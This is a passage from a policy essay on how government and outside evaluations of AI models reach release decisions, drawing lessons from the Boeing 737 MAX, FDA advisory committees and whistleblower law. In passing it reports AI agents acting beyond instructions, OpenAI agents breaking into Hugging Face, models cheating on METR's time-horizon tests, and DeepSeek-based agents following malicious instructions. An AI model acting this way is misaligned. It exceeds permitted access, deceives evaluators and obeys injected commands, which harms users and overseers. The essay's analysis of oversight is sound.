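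The centre still shares some of what it learns from testing. On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents take serious actions that nobody told them to take. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these include assessing the risks before a training run and starting or resuming the run only when the company's leaders are satisfied. The practices draw partly on CAISSI's experience of testing advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, so lessons from the tests can still reach every developer. Those lessons can help engineers design safeguards, but they don't show whether a particular model failed.

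### The UK AI Security Institute and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It can give its findings directly to a developer and, through the department, to ministers. It also publishes some of them. It is not a regulator and does not certify models as safe.

A British minister may receive a full and alarming finding about an AI model but has no specific legal power to hold the model back. This is almost the reverse of Ajax, where the minister could withhold approval but had not received the full findings. With an AI model, the minister can press the company, warn the operators of hospitals and power grids, or propose a law. The person who decides on release works at the developer, so escalating a finding within the British government does not bring it to them.

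OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and UK AISI published its report on the model 25 days later, on 28 September. Government testers had examined Astra before its release and could have given OpenAI their results weeks before publishing anything, so the dates do not show that the findings arrived too late.

Earlier cases suggest a gap of this length is normal. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 and published their report 28 days later, on 19 November. They also tested OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December that year and published that report 13 days later. In each case the developer could have known the main results at launch, but its customers did not.

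The important question is therefore what OpenAI had received by 3 September, and the public dates do not show this. If it had the complete results, it released the model knowing them, with safeguards it considered adequate. If it had only early results from part of the tests, some of the findings came too late to inform the decision. A published report could settle this by identifying the version tested and giving the dates when the testers got the model, when the developer got the results, and when the developer began the release.

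The delay matters more to customers than to OpenAI. A bank that gained access in the first three weeks had to rely on OpenAI's own account of Astra's risks.

### The EU AI Office's legal powers

The AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models on behalf of the European Commission. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to use four powers against their developers:

1. It can demand documents and information.
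2. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to give them access. It can do this when the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a severe risk.
3. It can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

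For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information. This gives it an advantage over CAISI and UK AISI, because a company has much less room to exaggerate when the Commission can check its report and punish a false one.

These powers mostly work after release, because companies that have signed the EU's code send their safety reports only around the time they launch. If the Office then finds a serious problem, the Commission can make the company withdraw the model. Withdrawal takes effect almost at once when the model runs on the company's own computers, but it works much less well when people have downloaded the model.

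The Office must also know that there is something to ask about, because a company can answer every question truthfully without volunteering a result that nobody requested. The law also lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Office to a model that may pose a serious risk. The powers are very new, so there is little experience of how they work against a developer that resists.

### The argument over secrecy

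Officials have a strong case for keeping some results secret. A report that a model can break into a type of industrial control system would help attackers choose a target before the owners could protect their systems. Publishing a benchmark would let developers train their models to do well or badly on it, which is why Google keeps some of its test questions from its developers.

A Semafor columnist writes that the framework may mainly serve to give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive cyber abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. He also thinks there is little to hide so far, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe.

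Officials disagree about testing. Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security to count for more in judging models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then a White House adviser, and others warned that overzealous testing could slow releases and hold back innovation, whichever agency ran it. OpenAI argued for keeping CAISI strong, perhaps because it values competent testers, but it also has an interest in dealing with a civilian agency it knows rather than with security officials who might delay its products.

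Most of the critics accept that some details should stay secret. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide "how the program works". Protect Democracy has likewise asked for the procedure, the terms of participation, the participants and the criteria for early access, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. The critics come from both parties. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer under President George W. Bush, said nobody really understood what would put a model in the "penalty box".

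A hospital buying a model today cannot tell whether the government tested the model and found little, tested it and found dangerous abilities, or never tested it because the developer declined. CAISI used to help buyers make such choices. Its 2025 assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek found that agents built on the most secure of them were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on leading American models. Buyers could act on that finding, and it did not explain how to carry out an attack.

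TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports Protect Democracy's argument that Congress needs the details of the programme to oversee it. Without them, a committee cannot judge whether the NSA has enough staff or whether a developer gets easier treatment than its rivals. Researchers cannot tell whether the government tests for the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face, so they may repeat the government's tests or skip ones they wrongly assume it has run.

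There is therefore a good case for keeping the benchmark and unfixed weaknesses secret, but a poor one for keeping the seven-page procedure secret. Results for individual models fall in between. The government could publish a broad verdict when a model is released and withhold the technical evidence until the developer had fixed any faults. As with the public editions of DOT&E's reports, the risk is that the public version would contain almost nothing.

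### Proposals to strengthen the order

Under the order, the NSA helps to set the threshold and its director decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the agency able to catch its errors. The Federation, a science policy group, proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These non-profit institutions work under long-term government contracts and already have secure buildings and technical staff. Limits on outside work keep them from depending on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

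The proposal would make assessors independent of the developers but much less so of the government. One of the Federation's candidates is an NSA-sponsored centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so the centre would be checking its own sponsor's work. A centre sponsored by another agency would be a better choice.

The assessors would also need their own methods. Suppose the NSA's test wrongly clears 10 dangerous models out of 100. An assessor with different tests might catch seven of them. An assessor who reran the same benchmark would probably catch very few, because the rerun would leave out the same things. The Federation accepts that another assessor would take more time and money but considers both manageable. That is plausible if both teams work within the same 30 days, but less so if one has to wait for the other.

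The Federation's other proposal is for NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on the function an organisation performs. This is easier to support because a rural water company could see whether it qualified and apply, and a rejected applicant would have grounds to object. The government could still keep the partners' names secret, which is sensible because anyone with early access to a powerful hacking model is an attractive target for thieves.

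Neither change would by itself get a finding to the person at the company who decides on release. To do that, the order would need to guarantee that each developer gets a usable version of the result before launch, and that it goes to someone with the clearance to read it and the authority to act on it.

Congress is considering stronger measures. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would replace voluntary access with a mandatory NSA review backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Developers could no longer opt out, but an independent check on the NSA's judgment would become more important, because a mistaken result could keep a good model from its users. In the House, Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits when AI systems help build their successors, according to *November 2026 US Tech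 Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

In August, Trahan said it was disappointing that the White House had blocked the framework's release. Her party won majorities in both houses in November, so from January its committee chairs can subpoena the seven pages that the freedom-of-information request failed to obtain. The White House may still claim executive privilege to resist a subpoena.

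## What gives a finding force: vetoes, written answers, publication and protected dissent

A finding can reach the decision-maker complete and on time and still change nothing, because the decision-maker has more to lose from a delay than from the harm. A simple rule shows how large this problem can be. Let p be the chance that the feared harm occurs, L the loss if it does, and D the cost of a delay long enough to prevent it. Holding the release is worthwhile when

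p × L > D.

If a delay costs $10 million (D) and would prevent a possible loss of $500 million (L), waiting is worthwhile when the probability of that loss (p) is above 2 per cent. But a programme manager often bears the whole cost of a delay and only a small part of the loss. A manager who would bear a tenth of the loss, or $50 million, waits only if p is above 20 per cent. At a risk of 8 per cent, waiting would avoid $40 million in expected losses at a cost of $10 million, but the manager counts only $4 million of those losses and releases the system.

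Giving the decision to the evaluator could produce the opposite error, holding back systems that are well worth releasing. An evaluator who would take all the blame for an accident but feel only a tenth of the harm from delay would hold back any system with a risk above 0.2 per cent. The rule also assumes that waiting removes the danger. If the engineers have only an even chance of finding a fix, the threshold doubles from 2 to 4 per cent.

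Four devices can change who decides, what they know or what they stand to lose.

| Device | What it changes | Failure it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Veto or binding gate | Someone other than the manager must agree to the release | Finding never produced, if the gate requires a test; finding overruled |
| Advice that needs a written answer | The decision-maker must give reasons for going ahead | Finding never delivered; finding overruled without a reason |
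| Publication | Outsiders can blame the decision-maker, who then bears more of the loss | Finding weakened; finding overruled because few people knew of it |
| Protected dissent | An employee can take the finding around the reporting line | Finding never delivered; finding weakened |

### A binding gate: the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can keep an airliner from carrying passengers in the United States by refusing to certify its design, and no evaluator of AI models has comparable power. Yet the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots.

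The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to approve parts on its behalf. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its tone is often prosecutorial, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own documents.

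Those documents contain information about MCAS that did not reach the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but the investigators found no evidence that any of the four authorised employees who knew about it told the FAA. In 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a "new function" might lead to more certification work and pilot training, and an authorised employee agreed to the plan. In 2016, another authorised employee raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but these did not reach the FAA either.

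In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speeds. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. Investigators could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Some of these omissions broke no rule, because the authorised employees had no general duty to pass on what they knew. They also had reasons to keep quiet. In Boeing's 2016 survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA kept its veto throughout, but many of the people supplying its evidence depended on Boeing for their jobs.

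A regulator can also use its veto badly even when it has the evidence. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts on a rudder cable issue on the MAX and lightning protection on the 787, another Boeing aircraft. A veto gives outsiders more reason to influence whoever holds it. In a draft survey from 2020, 56 per cent of the FAA's certification employees said that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety.

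### The decision to keep the MAX flying

In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX would have more than 15 fatal crashes over about 30 years. The agency expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying in the meantime. A review board in Seattle saw the estimate, but the committee's staff could not establish which senior leaders had seen it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the staff he was not familiar with the details.

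The decision is easier to defend than the estimate of 15 crashes suggests, because that estimate was for a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft and only 387 were in service by March 2019. If all 4,800 flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. At that rate, 387 aircraft had about a 2 per cent chance of a fatal crash in the seven months before the expected fix.

But the estimate assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. If the true figure was one in ten, the chance of a crash before July was about 21 per cent, and the case for grounding the aircraft was much stronger. The 2012 simulator test was a good reason to doubt the one-in-100 assumption. Boeing kept the result to itself, which weakened the FAA's judgment both before certification and after the first crash.

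### Repairing a delegated gate

Congress kept delegation but tried to make the authorised employees more independent. *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) reports that the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 made it unlawful to put undue pressure on these employees or give them work unrelated to certification. The FAA must approve each of them directly, according to Business Traveler USA's *Congress Passes FAA Management Reform*. It must also appoint safety advisers who stay in contact with them throughout certification, and it can fine supervisors who interfere, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. The safety advisers address the MAX failure most directly, because they give an engineer with a worrying simulator result a named contact at the FAA.

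The FAA has also tried a promising way to check a delegate's work. After the crashes it stopped Boeing from issuing the MAX's airworthiness certificates, which are the final approval for each finished aircraft. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of them again, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. Over eight months the two had comparable findings on production quality, and Boeing regained full authority to issue the certificates on 20 July 2026, as the FAA (2026) announced. Boeing knew about the comparison, so its inspectors may have been more careful than usual. The trial also checked only whether finished aircraft were fit to leave the factory, and an aircraft that matches its approved design can still be dangerous if the design is faulty, as it was with MCAS.

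Aviation's long safety record supports having a certification gate, even a delegated one. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger death, although manufacturers' employees did much of the certification. The gate was only part of the reason, since better training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed.

A veto will also stop some safe systems, because evaluators make mistakes. Suppose 5 of 100 planned releases are dangerous, and a test catches four of them but wrongly flags a tenth of the safe ones. A veto based on that test would stop 13 or 14 releases, most of them safe. If each delay costs $10 million and each dangerous release would cost $500 million, the delays cost about $135 million and prevent $2 billion in losses. The veto stops being worthwhile when a delay costs more than about $148 million, which is possible for a leading AI model. But the loss from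 a dangerous model could also be far above $500 million, so the cost of delay alone can't settle whether a veto is worthwhile.

An AI gate would be harder to run than the FAA's, partly because models change much faster than certified aircraft and partly because aircraft engineers work to detailed written standards. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied widely depending on how METR counted cheating, so a gate based on that measure would need a rule for which estimate to use. A government with few testers would probably have to delegate much of the work to the developers' employees, as the FAA did with Boeing.

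### Advice that needs an answer: the FDA's committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on some decisions. The experts hear from the company and FDA staff, usually in public, and often vote. They cannot approve or block a drug, but federal drug law requires the responsible official to announce a decision within 90 days of a committee's recommendation or explain why there isn't one yet. The official must also document the reasons for the decision.

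Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied 376 advisory committee meetings with votes between 2008 and 2015 in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* that 271 of these meetings concerned a product's first approval, 78 a new use for an existing product and 27 a safety action. The FDA's final action agreed with the committee 78 per cent of the time.

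In three-quarters of the disagreements (about 62 cases), the FDA was more restrictive than a committee that had voted favourably, and in the rest (about 21) it was less restrictive after an unfavourable vote. Disagreement was more likely when the committee itself was divided. Zhang and colleagues found no association between disagreement and media coverage, statements by members of the public or committee members' conflicts of interest.

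An agreement rate of 78 per cent is weaker evidence of the committee's influence than it seems, because the FDA's staff and the committee looked at the same trials and might have agreed without ever meeting. The 21 cases in which the FDA overruled an unfavourable vote are a small share of all 376 votes, but they are better compared with the unfavourable votes alone. If a quarter of the votes were unfavourable, the FDA overruled more than a fifth of those.

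The direction of the disagreements is even less likely to carry over to AI. The FDA does not sell drugs and gets much of the blame if one turns out to be harmful, so it has good reason to be more cautious than its advisers. An AI developer earns revenue from a release, so if it overruled its evaluators a fifth of the time, it would probably do so mostly to launch.

### The approval of Aduhelm

The FDA's best-known disagreement with a committee concerned Aduhelm, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 after an early analysis predicted they would fail. In the fuller data, a high dose seemed to slow patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, ten of the committee's eleven members voted against treating the favourable trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain.

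The FDA approved Aduhelm in June 2021 and explained why. It used accelerated approval, a faster route that lets the agency rely on an indirect measure reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Aduhelm clearly removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The FDA had not asked the committee to vote on whether removing amyloid was a good enough measure. Three committee members resigned in protest.

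The FDA's answer was therefore formally complete but avoided the committee's objection. The members had said there was too little evidence that patients did better, and the FDA replied with a new argument that did not yet require such evidence. A stronger rule would have required the agency to take that argument back to the committee before deciding.

The FDA may still have been partly right about amyloid. A later trial of lecanemab, which also removes amyloid, found that the drug modestly slowed decline, and the FDA gave it full approval in 2023. Biogen announced in 2024 that it would stop selling Aduhelm, which Medicare had covered only within clinical trials. The FDA had also approved other drugs after unfavourable votes. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* lists eteplirsen in 2016 and selinexor in 2019 alongside Aduhelm.

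An agency can also avoid having to answer advice by not asking for it. The FDA chooses which drugs to refer to its advisory committees, and it has held fewer committee meetings over the past decade, according to *FDA follows most adcomm recommendations, study says* (Craven, 2023). An AI company required to answer its evaluators could do the same unless it were also required to commission an evaluation.

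A written answer is probably the easiest of these measures to adopt. OpenAI already commits to recording its advisory group's decisions and reasons. It could also quote each outside evaluator's finding, state whether it accepts the finding, and name the person who decided to proceed. It could show this answer to the evaluator and the board before launch without publishing any dangerous detail. Any rule requiring such answers should demand a reply to each finding, because otherwise a company could comply by writing only "we considered these results carefully."

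### Publication and the meaning of silence

Publication can make a decision-maker bear more of the loss. If making a warning public raises the share of blame a manager expects for ignoring it from a tenth to half, the threshold for waiting falls from 20 per cent to 4 per cent. Publication also lets readers compare a summary with the original, which is why DOT&E's identical report to Congress is hard to soften.

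Under some conditions a company will voluntarily publish even bad results. Paul Milgrom made this argument in "Good News and Bad News" (1981), using a model in which a seller can prove a product's quality or stay silent, but cannot lie. Crawford and Sobel's programme manager, by contrast, could make any claim because nobody could check it.

Suppose AI models' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and buyers know that each developer has seen its own score. If every developer stayed silent, buyers would assume the average, 50, so developers with scores above 50 would publish them. Buyers would then assume an average of 25 for the rest, so those above 25 would publish too, and so on. In the end, only a developer with the lowest possible score would have no reason to publish, and buyers would treat silence as a sign of a terrible result.

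This reasoning fails when buyers do not know whether a result exists, a case the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. If each developer has a three-in-four chance of having a score, those with scores below 33 do better by staying silent. Half of all developers are then silent. Half of these have no result, and their models average 50, while the rest are hiding scores that average about 17. Buyers reasonably assume a score of 33 for any silent developer, so one with a score of 20 gains 13 points in their estimate by staying silent. If only half the developers have scores, the cutoff rises to 41.

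Real audiences may be more trusting than the model assumes. In a laboratory experiment by Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin (2021), some players could reveal or withhold a number, and others guessed the withheld numbers. The guessers knew that a number existed but still tended to guess too high. People choosing an AI model are likely to be even less suspicious, since they often don't know who has tested it.

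A register of evaluations would let readers learn much more from the absence of published results. It could list the model version, evaluator, subject and date of each evaluation without giving any results. Medicine has public registers of clinical trials partly because a reader who knows that a trial took place can ask what happened to it. A register of evaluations would also restore some of the information buyers lost when CAISI stopped publishing its assessments.

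A register would also avoid most of the risk that publication helps attackers. The public would learn that someone had tested a model for cyberattack skills, but not which attacks had worked. Details could follow after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. This works less well for AI models if retraining takes longer, or if people have already downloaded copies that the developer cannot recall.

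Compulsory publication can discourage testing, because a company that must publish every result may decide not to commission a test. Compulsory publication is therefore safest when testing is also compulsory, as it is for major American weapons.

### Protected dissent and California's SB 53

Many safety findings begin with an employee who notices something before the organisation has an official view. SB 53, the California law that requires the companies to publish their frameworks, protects some of these employees. It bars developers from punishing them for reporting serious dangers, or from using contracts or policies to stop them from reporting.

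Protection under SB 53 depends on what the employee reports. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees can report that a developer has hidden a critical safety incident, failed to follow its framework or made materially false statements about it. Explicit protection for reporting a catastrophic risk itself covers only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which should include most in-house evaluators but not an ordinary software engineer who comes across a problem.

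SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An employee who reports such a risk needs reasonable cause to believe in it, and early warnings are often too vague for that. An OpenAI tester who thought the GPT-4o update "felt slightly off" could not have met that standard. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that the law's protections for whistleblowers are inadequate as written but could become much better if the state interprets them generously.

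Under California's AI whistleblower law, employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager with authority over them or someone at the company with the power to investigate, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Outside evaluators are not on that list, so this part of the law would probably not protect conversations like those that two OpenAI researchers believe led to their dismissal.

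The evaluators may have no protection either. Early drafts of the law protected contractors, board members and corporate officers, but the final amendment limited protection to employees, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. The METR staff working inside Anthropic are METR's employees, not Anthropic's. Lawmakers had a reason to limit who was covered, since a company cannot easily protect its secrets if thousands of contractors may disclose them. But including contractors would have carried less risk than the companies might fear, because disclosures to the attorney general are not public.

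A large developer must also run an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. It must send the person who made the report monthly updates and inform its directors and officers at least once a quarter. Concerns can then reach the board without a manager blocking them, much as they could through the independent contact Sheldon recommended for Ajax. Quarterly reporting suits a recurring problem better than an imminent launch, because directors might not hear about a fault reported two weeks before a release until two months after it.

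Little evidence exists yet on whether employees use California's law. The state's anonymised annual summaries of incidents begin only in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, and no employee appears to have publicly brought a case under the law.

Congress has considered wider protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover employees and contractors nationwide. It would protect reports of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current session ends in January 2027, supporters will have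 to introduce it again.

### When speaking up is safe but useless

Legal protection cannot make a manager act on a warning. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory that built the 737 MAX, emailed its general manager, who could have slowed the line, to say that schedule pressure was damaging quality and that he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. They met five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told the manager the military would have halted production over such problems, and that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to increase production. Pierson's concerns were about the factory, not MCAS, so acting on them might not have prevented the crashes.

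The FAA's draft staff survey suggests that this sense of futility may be more common than fear. Of those who replied, 34 per cent gave fear of retribution as one reason employees do not report safety problems, while 49 per cent believed the agency would not address the concerns they raised. The two questions differed, so the figures are not precisely comparable. A ban on retaliation addresses only the fear. SB 53's monthly updates may do more about the sense of futility, provided the developer has to report what it changed and not merely that it is still investigating.
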